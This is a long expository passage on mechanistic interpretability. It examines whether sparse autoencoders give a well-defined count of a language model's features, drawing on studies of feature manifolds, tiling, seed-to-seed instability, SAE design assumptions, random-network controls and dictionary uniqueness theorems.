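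The argument may not cover every kind of SAE. Varying distances discourage tiling, probably because a ReLU latent uses a fixed offset to stay off outside its own patch. An offset that confines a latent to 20° on either side when points lie at distance 1 would let it spread to 62° at distance 2 and would keep it off at distance 0.5. An SAE that keeps the k strongest latents doesn't need a fixed threshold, because doubling a vector's length doesn't change the ranking of its latents. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU encoders on the spheres, and both have thresholds.

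Their estimates of α are weaker. They sorted the latents in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection for the Gemma models, by how often they activated. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, which they took to mean an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula the power is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative, which the model does not allow. Composites and tiles also distort the frequencies of latents. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rates at which language models improve with size. It puts α at 0.07 or 0.34, depending on whose measurements one uses.

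They also looked for tiles directly. If many latents tile a small manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents (at most about a hundred) had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one dictionary of some 262,000 latents, all those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image network Inception v1 had many more near-duplicates, but these could just be copies of the same latent.

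This is decent evidence against very fine tiling of curves and surfaces. A circle needs at least 26 evenly spaced latents before the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 0.97. It is weak evidence about manifolds with more dimensions, which are the most likely to absorb latents, because a sphere in eight-dimensional space has room for more than 100,000 directions with no two that similar. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real SAEs.

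Bhalla and colleagues took manifolds they already knew about and asked how SAEs cover them. They distinguish three patterns:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, like the four latents for the circle.
- In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and the regions hardly overlap.
- In *dilution*, several latents are active in every region, the groups overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

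In a test with artificial data, they mixed 48 known manifolds, four at a time, in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active, and did worse with fewer or more. With fewer, latents responded to unrelated parts of several manifolds. With more, redundant latents were active at each point. The number of latents per manifold therefore depended on the researchers' choice of L0, the number of active latents, even though the manifolds and the dictionary size stayed the same.

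They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct the manifolds for quantities such as age, temperature, colour and the year. Accuracy kept rising as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needed, which is the pattern of dilution. On the manifold for the year, most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A researcher who looked at these latents one by one might record "years ending in 7" as a feature and would have no sign that it belonged to a curve.

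So real SAEs do spread manifolds over more latents than necessary. But the experiment used only two dictionary sizes, so it doesn't show whether the surplus grows without limit as dictionaries grow, as the pessimistic case in Michaud and colleagues' model requires.

### Counting each manifold once

If tiles inflate the count, we could count the manifold instead of its tiles. Results from Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds are the more stable unit. Across the SAEs they compared, the latents' joint activity on a given manifold matched well, even though individual latents matched poorly.

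To count the manifolds in an existing dictionary, we would have to work out which latents belong to the same manifold. Grouping latents by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues did, is unreliable because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with patterns of activity. They fitted an Ising model, which estimates whether each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of the other latents. Latents with strong links of either kind probably share a manifold. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements. However, some latents respond to several things at once, which blurs the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround.

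The alternative is to build manifolds into the dictionary from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of b directions that switch on or off together. An active block can contribute any point in its b-dimensional subspace, and the sparsity rule limits the number of active blocks, regardless of how many directions are used inside each. A circle then needs one block with b = 2, and cutting it into tiles would not reduce the number of active blocks.

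On artificial mixtures of known manifolds, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, while the best match in an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. Fel and colleagues then returned to the curve detectors of Inception v1, neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles. Earlier work with SAEs had found more such detectors, which filled most of the gaps between the neurons' angles, but a single block covered every angle. Fel and colleagues conclude that the long list of curve detectors was an artefact of the method and "not a property of the network".

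The single block was more complicated than a circle. As the curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution traced three main loops in different planes, which went round once, twice and three times and accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. One could count the loops as three features, but a single angle determines the position on all three, which is a good reason to count them as one.

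Blocks remove one source of inflation, but the researcher must still choose the block size and the number of blocks. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so Fel and colleagues chose the size by description length, which is the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, where the point lies in each, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself. Blocks save bits because there are fewer labels to record. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, compared with about 247 for naming 24 active latents out of 12,288, which is the same number of directions without the grouping.

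For the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description in one version of the method, and blocks of one to three dimensions did in another. The best block size fell as the number of blocks rose. Fel and colleagues trust the direction of this effect more than any particular value. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three, which suggests that the block size reflects something in the network.

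Nothing similar fixes the number of blocks. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and more blocks always reduced the error. They also note that a wide enough dictionary can cover one manifold with several small blocks, in which case blocks split as latents do. They suspect that the method would suit language poorly, so its success with images may not carry over to language models, whose features people most want to count.

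### Where does one manifold end?

A count of manifolds also needs a rule for when two points belong to the same one. One of Fel and colleagues' blocks for DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and images made to match points along it change smoothly from leaves to florets. This is a single block, although people usually count cabbages and cauliflowers as two vegetables.

Olah suggested continuity as a test. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is a reason to treat the days as one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found evidence of this. Mentioning an early hour moved a day's representation towards the day before, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the day after.

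Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the circle of days consists of seven separate states. They averaged the activation vectors for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the activation vector in an early layer with points evenly spaced along the curve. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. If the model treated the curve as continuous, the output should have changed at a steady rate.

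They also looked for anything in the gaps between days. Hours shifted the days in the directions Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues asked the model to predict the hour of a train, moving the model's representation along the circle had almost no effect, but moving it along the part of the early-to-late shift outside that plane changed the prediction by an hour or two. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the days again formed seven clusters with little between them.

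One objection is that English has only seven names for days, so the model's output has to jump from one to the next. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement with the weekday words excluded from the output, and the jumps became smaller but didn't disappear. Near the final layers, however, moving along the curve changed the output much more smoothly. The result also concerns only days, and a quantity such as temperature or brightness might well fill its curve. A general reply, from the theory of atomic features, is that sums of discrete features can produce manifolds.

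For the days of the week alone, we now have six possible counts:

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Manifolds | 1 |
| Dimensions of the plane that contains the circle | 2 |
| Latents that rebuild the whole circle exactly, up to two active at a time | 4 |
| Separate states, according to Gupta and colleagues | 7 |
| Latents that rebuild the whole circle with an error below 0.01, one active at a time | 19 |
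| Rays | infinitely many |

Seven seems the best count of the values that the early layers distinguish. We could still count these as one feature with seven values, just as we might count a playing card's suit as one property with four values.

Engels and colleagues offer a rule for this choice. A multidimensional feature is *reducible*, and should count as more than one, if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates fall into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. Their examples are the latitude and longitude of a place for the first case and the breed of a dog for the second. A continuous circle is irreducible because knowing how far right a point is leaves only two possibilities for how far up it is, however we rotate the axes.

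Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no rule with two scores. One measures the least information the two groups of coordinates share under any rotation, and the other measures how often the feature vanishes along some direction while it is active. The circle of days looked less reducible than typical clusters on both scores. But counting features with these scores requires a cut-off, and the definition doesn't give one.

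The scores also depend on the text. If the places in a set of documents filled a rectangular map evenly, latitude and longitude would be independent and would count as two features. In documents about ports around the Mediterranean, the places would form a rough ring, so no rotation would make the coordinates independent, and the same two directions in the same network would count as one feature.

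## Do different data, random starts and SAE designs give the same features?

The choice of text also limits which features an SAE can find. An SAE is trained only on the activation vectors that the network computes for some collection of text, so it can't find a feature that nothing in the collection activates. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together at strengths in a fixed ratio. If every Welsh text in a collection were a weather forecast and every forecast were in Welsh, the activation vectors would contain the sum of the two directions but never either one alone. A single latent would fit that sum perfectly, and more text of the same kind would not help the SAE separate the two features.

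### Rare concepts and London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before a dictionary has a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they found the latents that its name activated most strongly in Claude 3 Sonnet and had the model describe what those latents responded to. They then asked a human rater whether any of the descriptions was specific to that concept.

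Elements that appeared often in the text nearly always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this pattern, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

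London's boroughs show how much can lie below the threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The SAE may still have kept the information about the others, because several latents can specify a concept together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If Claude represents some boroughs through such combinations, those boroughs may not be separate features.

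The SAE's training text was also very similar to Claude's, so we can't tell whether a rare borough lacks a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's text or because Claude represents it only weakly. Training another SAE on text that mentions the boroughs far more often would help to separate the two explanations. If the missing latents appeared, the gap would have come from the first SAE's text, and the original count would have been too low.

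Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Researchers could use rare features to estimate how many features they have missed, but the estimate would cover only the kind of text they sampled. An ordinary collection of text may lack the inputs that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recommends that researchers test their methods on several kinds of text, including random strings of words, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. If a network has features that only such text activates, a dictionary trained on web pages will not contain them.

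### The same text, a different random start

An SAE's weights start out random, so two training runs on the same text can produce different SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the initial weights.

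Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents.

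Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 unmatched latents per SAE, and more than 100,000 across all nine. The proportion fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. If it does level off, every further SAE would add new latents to the pooled list.

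The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. The overlap was larger for SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each input. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries, which were smaller and used ReLU.

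Some of the latents without a match were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well where the latent was active. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, so someone who trained only the second SAE might have missed the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat its latents as a complete list of the features a model uses.

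### How unstable are the latents?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that SAEs can be much more consistent than this. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and paired the latents in a similar way. The average similarity between paired latents was 0.80.

The two results, 42% and 0.80, are closer than they look. Many pairs can fall below a similarity threshold of 0.7 while others are close to 1, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents are shared. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Even so, the rarest latents had an average similarity of only 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A small dictionary of common features may be fairly reproducible, while the rare features that make up most of a large count are not.

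Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose had found. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency, so the ranking may depend on how many such latents a training run produces.

The largest study so far supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with different random starts, and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents:

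| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

Counting only stable latents, to remove the effects of chance, still gives a number that depends on the SAE design. For this layer of GPT-2, it would give about 13,300 features with the ReLU design and about 8,200 with the last TopK design. The ReLU dictionary has the higher count but reconstructs the activations less accurately, so we can't choose between the two numbers on stability alone.

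The network also relies less on unstable latents. In the main experiment, they were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the reconstructions, with four times as many latents in the unstable groups to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstructions and to the model's predictions. The runs therefore have most of what the network uses in common, even when thousands of their latents differ.

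### What each design can find

Different SAE designs may also find different kinds of concept. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue that every design has a built-in assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and misses concepts arranged differently.

A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept's activation vectors from all the others. JumpReLU latents have the same limitation. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active if its value is among the k largest. This depends mainly on the angle of the activation vector, so each concept needs its own range of angles to be singled out. Fixing k also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents, although some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

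Suppose a network represents three states of a counter by vectors of lengths 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction. One ReLU latent can respond only to the longest vector, and another can respond only to the shortest if it points the opposite way and has a positive offset. No ReLU latent can respond only to the middle vector, because a ReLU latent responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that contains the middle vector also contains one of the others. A TopK encoder without offsets can't single out any of the three, since a vector's length doesn't affect the ranking of its latents. Latents that each respond only to vectors near a particular point could single out all three. A researcher who looked for latents that respond to a single state would therefore find two, none or three, depending on the SAE design.

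Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE of this last kind, called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from learned points. The number of active latents can vary from input to input. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, describes tests on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, and TopK had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than k, but SpaDE handled both. The standard designs had similar trouble with a small language model trained on formal languages and with the vision model DINOv2.

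SpaDE is not clearly better for counting, however, because it covers feature manifolds with tiles, and the number of tiles depends on their size. Bhalla and colleagues describe the underlying choice as whether to treat concepts as directions or as points. Combining the latents from several designs wouldn't avoid this choice, since the combined list could include the same concept both as a direction and as a set of points. We also don't know how many of a language model's concepts the standard designs miss. Hindupur and colleagues cite days arranged in a circle and concepts stored at different magnitudes, but these examples don't show how common such arrangements are.

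### Networks that have learned nothing

If the list of features depends on the text, the random start and the SAE design, we need a way to check that it also describes the network. One control is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of many sizes and randomizing their weights in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs for trained models, and automatic descriptions of their latents scored similarly.

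A network with random weights still computes different activation vectors for different words, so its activations preserve much of the structure of the text. A latent for the word "lock" in such a network would respond to something that is really in the activations, although training did not put it there. Finding such latents in random networks therefore doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are illusions. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the network learned and computes with. They recommend using random networks as a routine comparison, along with measures of how abstract the latents are.

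The result is a bigger problem for a count of interpretable latents. The text alone is enough to produce some latents for words and fragments of words. The count would include these latents, and their descriptions would not distinguish them from the others.

Reproducibility is a better test than description scores of whether latents reflect what a network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents' descriptions still scored well, but the proportion of stable latents fell sharply. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore seem to depend on something it learned. This is the best evidence here that the number of stable latents depends partly on the network, though it also depends on the SAE's design.

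### Directions that hardly move

A second control leaves the network unchanged and restricts the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with versions whose encoder weights or decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values. A milder version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

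The mildly restricted SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on several tests. Descriptions of their latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. The best single latent detected a given concept with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72, and edits to the model's knowledge scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. With JumpReLU, the restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE.

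"Close to random" is a generous description of these directions. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, and the final direction can then be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a learned direction at right angles to it. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction is thirty times that. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should be active, and the descriptions are about exactly that. When the researchers fixed a component completely, performance fell much further. Fixed decoder directions explained 58% of the variance and a fixed encoder 60%, and with a fixed encoder only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. *Sanity Checks* presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and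 on that it is convincing. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

The same formula may partly explain why runs from different random starts disagree. Suppose that two runs learn the same direction u but each keeps 0.8 of its own random start. The two random parts are almost at right angles, so the similarity between the final directions is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Paulo and Belrose's rule would then count two different latents, although both runs learned u. Consistent with this, *Sanity Checks* found that the loss of an ordinary SAE stops falling early in training, while its directions are still near their starting points.

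If so, more training should bring the runs closer together, and Paulo and Belrose found that it does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the effect of the amount of data. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million activation vectors, and counted strict matches by the same rule:

| Activation vectors used | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
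|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million vectors, so the SAEs performed alike well before their latents matched. On a looser test, which requires only that a latent has the same partner whether paired by encoder or by decoder, 67% of BatchTopK latents passed with 5 million vectors. But in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the partners have the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, so some of the agreement may come from that shared start. The same caution applies to Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs had started from one random seed.

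The results also depend on which vectors researchers select. When Ghosh and colleagues chose vectors that were far apart instead of choosing at random, they tended to get longer vectors. The latents were usually easier to describe, but the reconstructions were worse.

Training longer doesn't remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK design on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

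### A real list can produce unstable latents

One training run does not give us the list of a network's features, because the features found vary between runs. Such a list could still exist, since results also vary on artificial data for which researchers wrote the list themselves.

Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average similarity between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

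Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the arrangement of features can have the same effect. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs found the same plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the region they occupy hardly changes from run to run. A network could therefore have a definite number of features in such a region even if no SAE reliably found them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

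Perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the list of features was right, either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it learns the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training succeeds and that there is only one best dictionary. But that dictionary can still consist of composites. In the coloured shapes example, the network has six features but the sparsity penalty favours nine latents over six, so every run could return the same nine, whatever its random start.

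## Could there be one correct set of features after all?

Mathematicians have proved that if the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, then under certain conditions no other set of directions could produce the same data, so only one list of features is possible.

### When sparse data have only one dictionary

Suppose each of M features has its own direction, and every activation vector combines at most K features. If K is 1, the vectors lie on M lines through zero, and we can read off the directions from enough samples. If K is 2, the vectors lie on planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for features A and B meets the plane for A and C in a line, which gives the direction of A. Larger values of K work the same way, with higher-dimensional spaces in place of planes.

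*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) turned this idea into a theorem, and *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved a version with weaker assumptions. Both theorems require that two different combinations of up to K features never produce the same vector. Three directions 120° apart in a plane meet this condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because A + B is the same vector as C with a strength of −1. If the features meet the condition and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary of M directions that reconstructs every sample exactly, using at most K directions at a time, is the same as the original except possibly in the order and scaling of its directions.

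The proofs use a great many samples. Aharon and colleagues need K + 1 for every possible combination of K features, and with 1,000 features and 10 per input, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Computer experiments suggest that far fewer samples are enough. Aharon and colleagues also assume that the rival dictionary passes the same test as the original, whereas Hillar and Sommer assume nothing about the rival except its M and K.

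Both theorems apply only if we fix both M and K. If M is free, a dictionary with one direction per sample can rebuild every sample with only one direction active at a time. If K is free, one direction per dimension is enough to rebuild any vector. The theorems therefore identify the features only if we already know how many there are.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed the condition on M. They allow a little noise and a rival dictionary that is larger than the original. For example, take 100 features in a 10-by-10 grid, where each input combines the features of one row or one column, so K is 10. Given enough samples, a rival that uses 10 directions per input must have at least 100 in total, and if it has 110, they include at least 90 of the original features. So if we know K, we can define M as the smallest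 dictionary size that works.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues go further and let both numbers vary. Their theory starts from a postulate, which is an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = Az(x) for every input x

Here f(x) is the activation vector, and the columns of the matrix A are M directions of length 1. z(x) lists the strength of each feature on the input. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to 2K of these directions, with positive or negative weights, comes close to cancelling out, which ensures that the strengths can in principle be worked out from the activation vector.

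The postulate alone doesn't make the dictionary unique. The strengths must also be *rich*, which means that for every choice of K features, there are inputs that contain no other features, and the strengths on those inputs vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. With two features, we can plot one strength against the other. If all the points lie on a few straight lines through zero, the strengths are not rich, because they keep to a few fixed ratios.

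Now suppose that someone proposes a rival dictionary that is also well behaved and also rebuilds every activation vector exactly. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues limits how it can differ from the original:

| Size of the rival | Fewer than K active | K active | More than K but fewer than 2K | 2K or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than M | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not excluded |
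| Exactly M | Impossible | Only the original | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Larger than M | Impossible | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

So K is the smallest number of active features possible with an exact dictionary, and M is the size of the smallest exact dictionary that achieves K. If the postulate and richness both hold, M depends only on the network and its possible inputs, not on anyone's settings, so the number of features is well defined in the strict sense. The M members of this dictionary are the atomic features.

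The proof starts with the inputs that contain only a chosen group of K atomic features. If the rival has K′ latents active at a time, each of these inputs lies in one of finitely many subspaces, each spanned by K′ of the rival's latents. Because of richness, these subspaces can't cover the inputs unless one of them contains the group's whole K-dimensional space, so K′ must be at least K. If the rival matches the original in both M and K, the spaces match one to one, and the argument about intersecting planes recovers each direction.

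The hard case is a rival with fewer latents. Peng and colleagues link each atomic feature to the latents that the rival uses to build it. By Hall's marriage theorem, each feature can be matched to a different linked latent if every group of features is linked to at least as many latents as it has members. Groups of up to 2K features meet this condition because their directions are independent. The researchers show that a larger group can fail only if some K or fewer features are linked to at least 2K latents between them. This can't happen if K′ is below 2K, because a single set of K′ latents builds all the features in such a group. Every feature can then be matched to its own latent, so the rival has at least as many latents as there are features.

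For most possible sets of directions, a smaller rival does much worse than 2K. Peng and colleagues give a new proof that if the layer has d dimensions, then for almost every choice of A, a rival of size M′ (itself larger than d) needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active latents on some input. With 3,072 dimensions, a rival that is 10% smaller needs at least 309. The directions in a trained network may not be typical, however, since related concepts may well have related directions.

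### What happens without richness

The coloured shapes are not rich if we describe them with six features. No input is both red and green, and blue and square always have equal strengths, so the inputs for that pair all lie on one line. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to the six separate features.

The theorem does apply to the nine composites. They rebuild every vector with K = 1, and in that case richness requires only that each composite occur at least once. The dictionary of six is smaller but has two latents active at a time, which is 2K, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The atomic features of this dataset are therefore "blue square" and the other eight combinations, the same answer the sparsity penalty gave.

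The answer changes if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently. The vectors for blue squares then spread out over part of a plane, and no finite list of composites can rebuild them exactly with only one active at a time. The six separate features can rebuild them exactly with two active at a time (K = 2). These features are still not rich in the sense of Peng and colleagues, because red and green never occur together. But the theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar covers them, because it requires much less variety in the combinations. For example, blue can be identified because blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles have only blue in common.

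So the correct number of features for the same nine coloured shapes is nine or six, depending on whether their strengths vary independently. Nobody has shown how independently feature strengths vary in a real network, and this probably differs between pairs of features.

Strictly speaking, no language model with a limited context is rich if K is above 1, because it has only finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set of points lies on finitely many lines. A finite version of the argument works if the number of inputs on which each combination of features occurs is more than K − 1 times the number of subspaces the rival has. A rival with 131,072 latents and 128 active has about 10⁴³⁹ subspaces. No collection of text is anywhere near that large, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 tokens. Richness is therefore more plausible if we count the features a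 network would use on any string, including gibberish, than if we count only those it uses on English prose.

Nested concepts break richness too, because no input contains "dog" without "animal". Here the directions are no longer unique. If p is the strength of the parent a and c is the strength of the child b, then for any λ that is zero or more,

pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

On the right, the parent has absorbed some of the child's strength, and the child's direction has shifted to compensate. But the new parent and child are active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. The number of features also stays the same, so only their directions are a matter of convention.

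This affects experiments that match latents by direction. If a and b are at right angles, the cosine similarity between b and b − λa is 1/√(1 + λ²), which falls below the usual threshold of 0.7 once λ exceeds about 1.02. Two dictionaries could then have latents for the same child feature, active on the same inputs, that don't count as a match.

### Common features come first

Theorem 1 concerns exact dictionaries, and every real SAE is inexact and may be far smaller than M. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain the i-th most common atomic feature, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m-th. A dictionary of m latents contains feature i if

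pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers a growing list of the most common features.

If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then T(m) is proportional to m^(1−α). The condition becomes i^(−α) ≥ constant × m^(1−α), which means that the number of features guaranteed is of order

m^(1−1/α)

This α is one more than the α in the manifold model, where the frequencies were proportional to i^(−(1+α)). With α at 1.5, making the dictionary 1,000 times larger guarantees only 10 times as many atomic features. With α at 2, it guarantees about 32 times as many. In both cases, the guaranteed features' share of the dictionary shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows.

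The bound seems pessimistic. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 known features, eight of them present at a time, and recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. With α at 1.6, 94% to 96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary matched the activity of a latent in every larger one.

The theorem has demanding conditions. No two features can always occur together, and their strengths must cover the whole range of possible combinations. The dictionary must also use the true K, which nobody knows for a real network, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible.

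### Three predictions

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different sets of text should share the features that are common in both sets, and large enough dictionaries should contain both parent and child concepts.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. The number of active latents rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the four smallest to 128 in the two largest.

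For the first prediction, they counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also retrained three of the sizes with 128 active latents and compared these with the same larger dictionaries as before:

| Dictionary size | Gemini, original L0 | Gemini, L0 of 128 | Nemotron, original L0 | Nemotron, L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
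| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70% is therefore the best result among the three sizes, and it is lower when the dictionary of 4,096 latents has an L0 of 128. Still, these shares are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace broad latents with narrower ones. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

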